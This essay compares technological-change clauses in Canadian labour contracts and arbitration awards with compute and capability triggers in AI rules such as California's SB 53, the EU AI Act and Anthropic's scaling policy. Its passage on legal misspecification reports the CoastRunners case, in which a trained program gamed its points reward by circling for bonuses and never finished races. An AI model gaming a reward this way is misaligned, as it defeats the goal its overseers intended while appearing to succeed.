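# Harm-specific triggers in AI governance: what labour arbitration shows about compute and capability thresholds

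## What a trigger is, in labour contracts and in AI rules

Many AI rules impose duties only once a condition is met, and that condition is the rule's trigger. For example, a company may have to test a model, report on it or take precautions only if it used more than a set amount of computation to build the model, or found that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Union contracts have had triggers of the same form since at least the 1960s, with protections for workers that apply only when the employer introduces a "technological change". Arbitrators and labour tribunals have had to decide case by case what counts as such a change, so there is a long record of how this kind of rule goes wrong, whereas AI rules are only a few years old and have no comparable record.

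The Canadian government employs over 100,000 clerical and administrative staff, according to *PA group* by their union, the Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC). The technological-change clause in their contract, Article 24 of the Government of Canada's *Program and Administrative Services (PA)*, requires the government to give the union at least 180 days' written notice of a technological change that will significantly alter employees' status or working conditions, and then to consult the union about it. In AI, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a company to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if its model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

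Triggers in labour contracts and in AI rules both take the form "if X happens, do Y". Writers on AI policy use that formula explicitly. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) discussed "if-then commitments", under which a company that finds capability X in a model must have protections Y in place or hold the model back. He calls X a tripwire.

Using labour disputes to interpret AI rules is an argument by analogy. No published study seems to have tested the analogy, and it fails in some important respects.

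### Grievances, awards and labour boards

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union that sets pay and working conditions for everyone the union represents. An employee who thinks the employer has broken or misread the agreement can file a formal complaint, called a grievance. Under the federal contract, she has 25 working days to file, and the grievance then goes through up to four levels of management. If every level rejects it, the union can take a dispute over the contract's meaning to an outsider, who hears both sides and makes a binding decision. The Canadian public service calls this person an adjudicator, but the more common term is arbitrator. An arbitrator's decision is called an award.

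Canada has rules on technological change both in labour contracts, which arbitrators apply, and in labour law, which public tribunals called labour boards apply. Peirce (1987), in *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada*, traced the contract clauses back to the mid-1960s and found the early ones vague. A typical employer promised as much notice as possible without naming a period. Unions lobbied for firmer rules, and in 1972 Parliament added provisions on technological change to the federal labour statute. Manitoba, Saskatchewan and British Columbia passed similar laws within about a year.

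The current text of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985) requires an employer bound by a collective agreement to give 120 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect a significant number of the employees the agreement covers. The union can then ask the labour board for permission to reopen bargaining mid-contract, and the employer must delay the change at least until the board rules. If the employer gave no notice, the board can stop the change for up to 120 days, reinstate displaced workers and order the employer to reimburse their lost pay.

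### Compute, capabilities and safety frameworks

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model does its tasks well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment on floating-point numbers, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal places. A compute threshold is a trigger set at some number of FLOP.

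Compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of the harm it exists to prevent. Legislators use it because a company can know the figure before it finishes the model, and because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the EU's own threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is meant to capture "the most advanced models". That threshold is two steps removed from harm, since an advanced model needn't be a harmful one. People in the field call the most advanced models of the moment frontier models. California's legislators adopted the term but defined it by compute, so whether a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model depends on whether it exceeds the threshold, regardless of what it can do.

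A capability threshold is closer to the harm. It is triggered when someone judges that a model has a dangerous ability. Most of these thresholds come from safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies publish which abilities they track and what they will do when a model reaches one. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy lists safeguards for this threshold, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft of the model.

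*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the first version of the policy also promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, and that frameworks like it became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has softened that promise. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. A developer can therefore weaken the required response in an if-then rule without changing the trigger.

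SB 53 uses both compute and capability thresholds. A company that meets the compute and revenue thresholds must write its own capability thresholds and assess its models against them.

### The five parts of a trigger

Triggers in both fields specify what event must happen, how large it must be, what must have caused it, which cases are exempt, and who decides whether these conditions are met.

| Part | Article 24 (Canadian federal staff) | SB 53 (California) |
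|---|---|---|
| Event | The employer brings in different equipment, material, systems or software, and its operation changes significantly | A developer trains a model above the compute figure; it must then assess the risk that the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control |
| Size | "Significant changes" in employees' status or working conditions | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
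| Cause | The change in operation is "directly related" to the new equipment or software | The model "materially" contributes to the harm |
| Exemptions | The 180-day minimum lapses in an emergency | Information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software where the model's part was not material |
| Who decides | The employer, then an adjudicator if the union pursues a grievance | The developer, under its own framework, with civil penalties for breaking the law |

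The trigger in Article 24 requires two events to occur. New software that leaves the operation unchanged does not count, nor does a reorganisation that costs people their jobs but keeps the old machines. This is a joint test, meaning that all its conditions must hold, so each added condition excludes more cases. The Canada Labour Code has the same structure. Peirce, summarising the 1972 law, put "or" between the two conditions where the statute now has "and", which would make the rule far broader. In the EU Act the conditions are alternatives. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the class with "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent ones.

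A single noun can also change what a clause covers. The definition in a contract proposal from PSAC (2016) still covered only "equipment or material", and a program that runs on a computer the office already owns is arguably neither. The federal clause now also covers "system or software", and PSAC's *Program Delivery and Administrative Services Group Tentative Agreement* records the same addition for Canada Revenue Agency staff.

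Drafters can use a number or an adjective to set how large a change must be to activate a trigger. The Code refers to "a significant number" of employees and lets the cabinet define that number by regulation. Before the board can reopen bargaining, it must also find that the change is likely to affect those employees "substantially and adversely", which is a second test of size. Using a number avoids arguments over what an adjective means, but it also lets everyone know exactly how far they can go.

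Cause is often the hardest part to prove, because employers seldom change one thing at a time. When layoffs follow a new computer system, a budget cut and a merger, someone has to decide which of them caused the layoffs. Some rules avoid this problem by leaving cause out. Under section 212 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (2021), an employer who ends 50 or more jobs at one establishment within four weeks must give the government 16 weeks' notice, whether the reason is automation or a bad year. This trigger is effect-based because it depends only on what happens to people. SB 53 is only partly effect-based. It has a casualty figure, but deaths count towards it only if they come about by one of the three routes in the table. If doctors reviewed a faulty dosing table and then used it, the resulting deaths would seem not to count, however many there were.

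Exemptions can narrow a trigger considerably. An employer escapes the Code's main technological-change sections if it gave notice of the change before bargaining opened, if the collective agreement has its own procedure for such matters, or if the agreement offers some help to affected workers and waives the sections. The Canadian Labour Congress, the national union federation, complained in 1972 that some of the provisions were "in effect, escape hatches", and Peirce thought that events bore this out. In California, amendments to the bill added some of the exemptions, including those for public information and lawful federal activity, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those in which harm actually results.

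Which side has to make the case matters a lot. In the EU, a model over the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider may contest this by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no systemic risk. The burden is therefore on the provider. Under the Canada Labour Code, a union that suspects an unannounced technological change must bring the case itself, within 30 days of when it knew or should have known of the change.

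### Three ways of failing

A trigger can miss a harm even when nobody evades it and everyone understands its wording correctly, because the proxy never covered that harm. Such a rule is underinclusive, meaning that it leaves out cases its purpose covers. An overinclusive rule takes in cases its purpose does not cover, such as a huge model with no dangerous abilities. The EU's right to contest is for those cases. California's legislators anticipated underinclusiveness in the findings that open SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

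Gaming a trigger means knowing where the line is and arranging one's conduct to stay outside it. PSAC's *PA Group* (2026), the union's current bargaining demands, tries to prevent this. It would make temporary staff permanent after three years without a break in service longer than 60 days, and the next clause would forbid the employer to create such a break artificially. SB 53 takes similar precautions. It counts later fine-tuning towards a model's compute total and affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold, so a developer can't easily avoid the rules by splitting up the training run or the company.

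Reinterpretation changes what a rule's words mean while the facts stay the same. Peirce reviewed the labour board cases and found that workers had mostly lost, partly because the boards used a highly restrictive definition of technological change. British Columbia was a partial exception. A party that both writes and applies a rule can go further and replace the words. Neither side can change Article 24 alone. In April 2026 PSAC asked for a new sentence requiring that technology "augment, not replace" employees' work, which it will get only if the government agrees. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy, and its own board must approve them. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023.

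In practice, gaming a rule and reinterpreting it overlap. A company does both when it splits a project to stay under a threshold and then argues that the halves are separate projects. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different remedies. Widening the proxy doesn't stop a biased interpreter from misreading the rule, and appointing a neutral one doesn't help if the proxy was never connected to the harm.

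### Where the analogy breaks

The biggest difference is who decides. An arbitrator has no stake in the result and hears arguments from both the employer and the union. Peirce describes a committee on technological change that B.C. Telephone and its union set up in 1978, with four members from each side and a neutral chair who could decide whatever the members could not. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a member of staff, make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same officer decides how to interpret the policy, and nobody argues the other side in either decision. In this respect, a safety framework is like a grievance procedure that ends with the employer's top management instead of going on to arbitration.

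Some outside checks exist. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request external review of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements, but they can't overrule anyone. The EU AI Act is closer to labour law, since the Commission can classify a model by its own decision.

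This difference doesn't obviously make the labour record less useful. If a clause misses cases even when a neutral arbitrator interprets it with the union's lawyer present, the same wording should miss at least as many when an interested party interprets it. That presumption could be wrong, because an arbitrator is bound by the text, while a company can choose to apply its safeguards before it is sure that a model has reached the threshold.

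Job loss is also visible and frequent. Workers know when they lose their jobs, and employers introduce new technology so often that negotiators learn from repeated disputes which contract wording fails. Catastrophes, by contrast, are rare. In choosing tripwires, Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. Years without an event on that scale can't show whether a threshold that no model has crossed is in the right place, or is in the wrong place and everyone has been lucky. The people at risk are also not parties to the rule. Under SB 53, a member of the public can report an incident to the state, but that is much weaker than a union's right to a hearing.

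A labour board that finds a breach can reinstate the worker with back pay, but no tribunal can provide a comparable remedy after a pandemic.

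## Why rules built on a proxy fail: the legal theory

In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, Korobkin (2000) defined a legal rule as a fixed result that follows from "one or more triggering facts", and gave a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example. Lawyers contrast rules with standards, such as "drive safely", which state an aim and leave someone to judge each case. Technological-change clauses and compute thresholds are mostly rules, although words like "significant" leave some room for judgment, as a standard does. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about why rules misfire.

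### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example in that argument is an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, thought the rule plainly covered cars, then asked whether it also covered bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases, which resemble an ordinary car in some ways but not others. The facts about a toy car don't settle whether the rule covers it, so someone has to decide, and Hart thought a sensible decision must draw on some idea of what the rule ought to achieve. He also expected new debatable cases to keep arising because people keep inventing things.

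Hart warned against judges deciding cases by picturing a standard example, picking out some of its features and treating those features as the test. For a vehicle, he listed that it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. An electric toy car passes this test, while a bicycle and an aeroplane fail it, whatever the rule is for. The definition of technological change in Canada's federal contract seems to be built the same way. It takes a typical case, new machines that change how an office works, and requires each feature of that case.

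Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his aeroplane example from a real case. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and fidelity to law* that purpose matters even in Hart's core. Suppose people want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller is right, a fair-minded interpreter can rescue a badly worded trigger by asking what it is for, whereas on Hart's view this is possible only in debatable cases, and a harm that falls clearly outside the words is not covered.

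### Why every rule misses something

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, described rules as generalisations that officials have "entrenched". For example, a legislature wants only responsible people to drive, so it sets a minimum age of sixteen. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some seventeen-year-olds don't, so the rule is both overinclusive and underinclusive, and the legislature knows this when it passes the law. The age limit is a rule because officials follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. If they could set it aside whenever it didn't serve its purpose, it would be only a rule of thumb. Having rules therefore means accepting some wrong answers. DeCew noted in a review of Schauer's book on the subject that Schauer did not regard such rules as defective.

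Narrowing a rule that covers too much seems to claim less authority than widening one that covers too little. Schauer imagined a restaurant with a sign that bans dogs. Staff who let in a well-behaved guide dog narrow the rule, and staff who use the sign to turn away a bear widen it. The difference matters more when a judge or a police officer applies the rule, because the legislature could have written "bears" and didn't. Schauer cautioned that this intuition depends on a prior view about which mistakes of official power are worse. Still, it suggests that courts will narrow an overinclusive trigger more readily than they will widen an underinclusive one, which is a problem if the missed cases are the dangerous ones.

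### Purpose, text and effect

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, restates these ideas in terms borrowed from AI engineering. Engineers distinguish between what they want a system to do (the ideal specification), the instructions they give it (the design specification) and what it does (the revealed specification). In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure. The program scored more by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over, without ever finishing the race. As it circled, it crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire.

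A law has the same three layers: its purpose, its text and its effect in practice. They can come apart in two places.

The first gap arises during drafting. Lawmakers often can't state their purpose exactly, or can state it only in terms nobody could check, so they use a proxy. The park rule might be meant to protect pedestrians, keep the air clean or reduce noise, and "vehicle" fits each aim differently. If the aim is to stop loud music, the rule misses portable speakers.

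The second gap opens after the law takes effect, as courts interpret its wording, people adjust to it and technology changes. A proxy that worked at first can stop working even if the wording stays the same. This happened to American limits on exporting supercomputers in the 1990s, when ordinary computers caught up. The article calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy and its effects fail to serve its purpose.

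Misspecification is different from ambiguity. A rule can be perfectly clear and still fail at nearly everything it was meant to do, while the park rule might work well enough even though it is ambiguous about bicycles.

One common cause of the second gap is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Companies can aim at a regulatory proxy, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its AI chips to fit under American export limits. Officials can also aim at it, by checking the number and forgetting what it stood for. The Institute's article focuses on the risk from officials, and recommends that lawmakers say openly when they are using a proxy.

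### Songs on a hard drive

American record companies and the makers of taping equipment disagreed about whether people could legally copy music at home until Congress settled the matter in 1992 with the Audio Home Recording Act. The Act let consumers make as many copies as they liked, but required the price of any digital copying equipment to include a royalty. According to a Senate report, one purpose was to set up a system to prevent "serial" digital copying, which means making copies from copies.

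According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Congress assumed that digital audio tape recorders would soon be in every home. It wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices", which it defined as devices able to copy a "digital musical recording". Its definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on an object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed", and a computer's hard drive is such an object.

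The tape recorders never caught on, but in the late 1990s Diamond Multimedia sold the Rio, a portable player that took MP3 files from a computer's hard drive, and the record companies sued. The trial judge refused to block sales but thought the Act did cover the Rio, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that the Rio was not a recording device under the Act, because it copied only from hard drives and songs on hard drives were not "digital musical recordings". The judges recognised that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law, since any manufacturer could escape it by passing the music through a computer first, but they still rejected the industry's broader readings as contrary to the Act's plain words.

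The Act was less than seven years old, and the gap remained in a later dispute over recorders built into cars. *I'm in Love With My Car*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes how the court applied the same exclusion. The plaintiff argued that some sections of the drives held only sound, but the court considered the whole disk, which also held programs.

Congress took a very different approach to piracy in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Its sponsors again predicted the wrong technology. They expected pirates to unscramble protected works with physical "black boxes", but pirates used free software. This time, though, the text covered any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly for that purpose, and courts applied it to the software. The Institute's article classes this law as a failure too, because it reached further than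 its drafters intended and raised free-speech problems. Those problems are real, but the broad wording still worked when the prediction proved wrong, unlike the narrow wording in the 1992 Act.

### Missiles that go part of the way round

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down on their target before they completed a full circle. On the accepted reading, only something that completes a full circuit of the planet counts as being in orbit, so the system did not violate the treaty. It also let Soviet missiles avoid the radar network that the United States had built to warn of an attack.

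The United States first responded by extending its warning systems until they could detect and track the missiles. In 1979, twelve years after the treaty, the Soviets agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

Of these two failures, the music law's was easier to foresee. The drafters knew about computers in 1992, because they wrote the exclusion, and they had tied the whole scheme to a tape machine that hardly anyone owned. They could have asked what would happen if people copied music with computers instead, without having to predict the MP3 player. They could not easily have known how soon it would happen.

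The treaty is harder to judge. The Institute's article lists it among rules that were well specified at first but that technology later overtook. This seems wrong, because the words "in orbit" already left out partial orbits when the treaty was signed. The article offers no evidence that American negotiators knew of the Soviet plans, but they could at least have expected a military rival to read the words literally and look for a way round them.

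### What each extra condition costs

A joint test makes misses much more likely, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much. Suppose a rule applies only when four conditions all hold, and each one holds in 60% of the harmful cases. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, so that knowing one of them holds tells you nothing about the others. The share of harmful cases that the rule catches is

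0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296,

or about 13%. It misses the other 87%, even though each condition, taken alone, fits most of the harm. To catch 90% of harmful cases with four independent conditions, each would have to hold in about 97% of them.

Four is a realistic number of conditions. The Canada Labour Code's test for reopening bargaining has two about the change itself and two about its size.

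Dropping a condition from a rule makes it cover more harmful cases but also more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that each condition holds in 20% of harmless cases, and that there are 1,000 harmful cases and 10,000 harmless ones.

| Conditions that must all hold | Harmful cases caught | Harmful cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 130 | 870 | 16 |
| Three | 216 | 784 | 80 |
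| Two | 360 | 640 | 400 |
| One | 600 | 400 | 2,000 |

Requiring three conditions instead of four catches 86 more harmful cases and adds 64 false alarms, a small number even though it makes the total five times as large. Dropping a second condition catches another 144 harmful cases but adds 320 false alarms, and dropping a third catches another 240 but adds 1,600. With these numbers, dropping the first condition adds by far the fewest false alarms for each extra harmful case caught. A rule that applied when *any* of the four conditions held would catch 974 of the harmful cases, along with 5,904 of the harmless ones.

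The number of false alarms per catch depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If there were 100,000 harmless cases instead of 10,000, dropping the first condition would add 640 false alarms for the same 86 catches. This is a serious problem for rules aimed at catastrophes, which are very rare by definition.

The first condition to remove from a rule should be one that is as common in harmless cases as in harmful ones, because it doesn't help distinguish them. If a clause is meant to protect people from sudden job loss, the requirement that technology caused the loss may be such a condition, since a clerk who loses a job in a merger is as badly off as one replaced by software. But the requirement makes sense if the clause is meant to share the gains from new technology.

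Conditions in real rules are rarely independent. A new computer system that affects many employees probably also changes how the office operates, and this overlap raises the catch rate. The joint test would catch 60% of harmful cases if the same 60% met all four conditions, but it could catch none if the conditions tended to exclude one another. The 13% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any actual rule.

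### The case for narrow rules

In March 1996, a Montana highway patrolman followed a driver named Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, then ticketed him. Montana's speed law set no numerical limit for that road. It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. The road was dry and almost empty, and the car was nearly new. The officer considered 85 too fast for that stretch because it was narrow and hilly, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been acceptable.

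When the case reached the state's highest court, a judge asked the Attorney General how fast he could legally drive a car in good condition on a clear day with little traffic. The Attorney General replied that it depended, ultimately on the officer's discretion. The state had about 190 officers on the road and gave them no specific guidelines on speed. The judge asked, "So I just don't know?" The Attorney General conceded that the judge didn't, though he thought the statute gave good guidance.

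In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down that part of the law as too vague. An ordinary driver could not tell what was forbidden, and the law left individual police officers, judges and juries to decide how fast was too fast. It listed factors but gave no method for weighing them. Working out a safe speed for a particular hill would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign.

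According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Schauer argues for "Speed Limit 55" over "drive safely" because the number is much easier to follow and to enforce consistently. The simple rule can be worth having even though some driving above 55 is safe and some driving below it is dangerous. A driver can check a speedometer and an officer can check a radar gun, and neither has to argue about what speed was safe in the conditions. A company deciding whether to train an AI model has the same interest in knowing beforehand which duties will apply.

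But Schauer thought people often overstated the argument from predictability, and he put more weight on how rules allocate power. An officer who enforces a 55 mph speed limit can measure speeds and write tickets, but she can't decide what speed is unlawful or excuse drivers she thinks are careful. If she were instead told to "ensure safe driving", she could make those decisions. This may be the best argument for narrow triggers in AI, because a company interprets its own safety framework. A broad duty to take adequate precautions would leave the company, which the duty is supposed to restrain, with far more discretion than a numerical threshold would.

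Some evidence points the other way. Numerical limits don't remove discretion if officials enforce them selectively. *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (Shill, 2020) discusses speed limits under the heading "Bright-Line Rules that Aren't". The Montana court applied a test for criminal laws, and American courts generally tolerate more vagueness where the penalties are civil, as they are under California's SB 53. Some broad laws have also lasted. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, declares contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal.

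Montana eventually combined a numerical speed limit with a general standard. Stanko's case pushed the legislature into adopting numerical limits, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an obituary of him by the local radio station KMPT. The Montana Legislature's later text, *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, sets limits such as 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on many highways, and also requires drivers to go slower when conditions call for it. The number gives everyone a clear upper bound, and the general duty covers dangerous driving below it. The court had also left the state's separate laws against reckless and careless driving in place, so the police could still act against someone who endangered others at any speed.

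### How often rules fail

Legal theory explains how a proxy can fail to serve a rule's purpose, but not how often this happens. Schauer's account implies that nearly every rule will misfire somewhere, and those misfires could be trivial or ruinous. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* asserts that misspecification is especially frequent in laws on emerging technology. Its evidence is a handful of cases chosen because they went wrong, and it acknowledges that it makes no detailed comparison with rules in other fields.

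Court records have a similar bias. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar whom Schauer quotes, wrote in 1930 that the cases people take to court are about as typical of disputes in general as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is of ordinary life. People settle the easy cases or never quarrel about them, so anyone who reads only judgments will think rules are more uncertain than they are. The same caution applies to arbitration awards, which come from disputes that neither side would drop.

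There is also a bias in the opposite direction, which may be the larger one for underinclusive rules. A worker whose layoff plainly falls outside the technological-change clause has no grievance worth filing, so her case produces no arbitration award.

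## How arbitrators read technological-change clauses

Peirce reviewed about twenty disputes over technological change that Canadian arbitrators and labour boards decided between 1971 and 1986. The facts were mostly simple. A machine, program or procedure had changed, and so had somebody's work. The two sides usually fought over whether the change had every feature the contract or statute required, and a union that failed on one feature could lose the whole case.

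### New equipment, new methods or both

Canada Post's machines sorted mail by postal code, so mail without a proper code needed extra sorting by hand. Management invented "phantom" codes, such as R4R 4R4 for Winnipeg, so that the machines could sort this mail. This removed one stage of hand sorting. The postal workers' contract required 120 days' notice of a technological change, and their union complained that management had violated this requirement.

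The contract defined technological change by listing three things, with a single "and" before the last. The first was equipment "different in nature, type or quantity" from what the post office had used before. The second was a change in how the post office processed mail, "related to the introduction of this equipment". The third was "any change in work methods and postal services operations" that affected at least one employee.

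An "and" in a list can mean that any one item is enough or that all of them are required. A discount for "children, students and pensioners" goes to anyone in one of those groups, but an advertisement for someone "honest, sober and punctual" asks for all three qualities. In 1978 David Beatty, the arbitrator in an earlier post office case, held that the definition required every condition to be met, so there had to be new equipment as well as new methods. In March 1985 Rodrigue Blouin, an arbitrator from Quebec, held that any one of the three conditions was enough. He thought a reorganisation of work could be as much a technological change as a new machine. If the parties had wanted the narrow definition, he argued, they would have set out the conditions as separate points with an "and" after each.

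Kenneth Swan considered both readings when he decided the phantom codes case. He admitted that the wording was uncertain, but he preferred Beatty's reading and thought Beatty's decision should have settled the matter. The codes had needed only some reprogramming and, in places, extra bins for the sorted mail. Swan did not regard that as new or modified equipment, so he found no technological change and the union lost.

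The text partly supports each side. The second item is a change related to "this equipment", so it can't happen without the first. If any one item were enough, the second would be redundant, and lawyers generally assume that drafters include words for a reason. The third item supports the opposite reading, because it covers "any" change in work methods and doesn't mention equipment. Swan's view of the bins is also open to question, since the definition included equipment that differed only in "quantity".

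That one word matters a great deal because a test that requires every condition to be met covers far fewer cases than one that any single condition can trigger. Postal workers under the same contract, in the same year, had very different rights depending on which arbitrator heard their case.

A change of software caused a similar problem for library workers at the University of Toronto in 1983, although Peirce considered their contract extremely strong by Canadian standards. It promised notice and consultation, retraining for displaced staff, a procedure for disputes about reclassified jobs and an employment guarantee for every regular employee. Six people lost their jobs after the library changed its software. The arbitrator, K. A. Hinnegan, held that the new software was not a technological change within the meaning of the agreement. The agreement did not define the term, and he accepted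 that several definitions were possible. The library had also been rescheduling work at about the same time, and he would not accept that the software had had a significant effect, which seems to have been a second reason for his decision. Because the contract's protections applied only after a technological change, they did not help the six people.

In another Toronto case that year, the lack of a definition helped the union. The Metropolitan Toronto Library Board had cancelled a computer project, brought in less advanced equipment and demoted a programmer. The arbitrator, Pamela Picher, ruled that a step down in technology was still a technological change. She reasoned that the parties would have written "technological improvement" if they had meant only improvements. Much like Blouin, she relied on the fact that the drafters could have chosen narrower words and hadn't. Hinnegan was equally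 free to interpret the term but read it more narrowly.

Most arbitrators probably had to define technological change themselves, at least for smaller workplaces. Peirce read 183 contracts that each covered fewer than 500 workers, and only about 5% defined the term.

Some arbitrators found a technological change only if the technology was completely different from anything the workplace had seen before. In 1971 an arbitration board ruled that the technology had not changed when Prince George Pulp and Paper stopped stripping and chipping its own logs, although some machines "may have been speeded up, given more power, or increased in size". In 1974 another panel ruled that bringing an old boiler back into use was not a technological change, even though an underqualified operating engineer lost his job as a result.

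A compute threshold would tend to produce the opposite error. Because it measures the size of a training run, it detects a more powerful machine but misses a new way of using the same machine, such as the phantom codes.

The federal labour board did accept one very large change, the move to a new grain terminal at Prince Rupert in 1984. Brian Keller, the board's vice-chair, compared the move to "going from the horse and buggy age to the jet age". Workers at the old terminal wrote the contents of each bin on a blackboard, while computers ran almost everything at the new one, which needed nearly three-quarters fewer people.

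Even so, the union gained very little. The employer had sent its notice on 31 August, after the union applied to the board, and the board counted the required 120 days from 1 September. Its decision, announced on 12 December, left the employer free to go ahead on 1 January. The board did confirm that the union still represented the workers at the new terminal.

### Counting the people affected

Manitoba Pool Elevators, a grain company, switched to computerised record-keeping and laid off more than half of its clerical group. In 1985 the federal board agreed that this was a technological change. But the Canada Labour Code also requires the change to affect "a significant number" of employees, and the board compared the layoffs with everyone the collective agreement covered, not just the clerks. The layoffs came to about 4% of that workforce, which the board did not consider significant.

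If more than half of the clerks made up 4% of the workforce, replacing every clerk would have affected less than 8% of it. By this method, an employer could probably abolish an entire occupation without a "significant" effect, as long as the occupation was small.

It was reasonable for the board to want a fairly large effect, because a ruling for the union would have let it reopen bargaining in the middle of a contract that also covered the other 96%. But the clause then protects people according to how many colleagues they have in other jobs, regardless of how badly the new technology hurt them.

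Putting a number in the law doesn't solve this. Saskatchewan's rule required a change to affect 20% of employees in any firm with more than 30, and the Manitoba clerks would have fallen far short. Arbitrators in British Columbia, however, sometimes treated the loss of a single job as significant.

California's SB 53 has a similar difficulty, because its casualty threshold of more than 50 people applies to "a single incident". If the same flaw in a model contributed to one death in each of 60 towns, someone would have to decide whether that was one incident, which would meet the threshold, or sixty, which would not.

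### One layoff with several causes

An employee of Reichold Chemical lost her job after the company set up a secretarial pool, changed some job functions, made a part-time worker full-time and replaced a computer terminal with a new machine. The arbitration board counted only the new machine as technological change. It held in 1975 that the contract's protections applied only if technological change was the primary cause of the job loss, and found that the machine was not the primary cause.

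A test of primary cause works badly when there are several causes. If four changes contribute about equally to a layoff, none is primary, so an employer who makes many changes at once is less likely to trigger the clause than one who makes a single change. Another possible test is whether the employee would have kept her job without the new machine. That is also hard to answer, but a change can meet this test without outweighing all the others.

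Canadian Newspapers had merged two newspapers in Victoria and introduced new technology, and 24 people lost their jobs. The workers had a technological-change clause that dated from 1974. In 1980 an arbitrator managed to separate the two causes, attributing only four of the layoffs to the merger, and ordered the company to reinstate the other 20 people.

The number of people laid off may explain much of the difference. An arbitrator with 24 layoffs can attribute some to the merger and the rest to the technology. A single layoff with four causes can't be divided this way, so the employee gets either full protection or none.

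Employers also argued that a change was not technological if they had made it for "economic reasons" or to become more competitive. The British Columbia board answered that most technological changes have economic reasons. A test that excluded economically motivated changes would exclude nearly all technological changes.

SB 53 requires a weaker causal link than the Reichold board did, since a model can contribute "materially" to a harm without being its main cause. The exemption for harms involving other software brings back some of the difficulty of proving that link, because a company could argue that the other software caused most of the harm.

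Peirce thought labour boards and arbitrators had a misleading picture of how technology arrives. Most technological change is gradual, affects a minority of the workforce at any one time and comes with other changes. Each of these features weakens the worker's case, because a gradual change may not count as new technology, a change that affects a minority may be too small to qualify, and a change that comes with others may not be the primary cause.

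### Jobs that change but survive

Dispatchers at Pacific Western Airlines used to receive messages about flight movements from customer service agents and control the information themselves. The airline then introduced a computer system and had the agents enter the information directly. The dispatchers' union objected, but in 1977 an arbitration board found the effects "too minimal to affect the security and integrity of the dispatchers".

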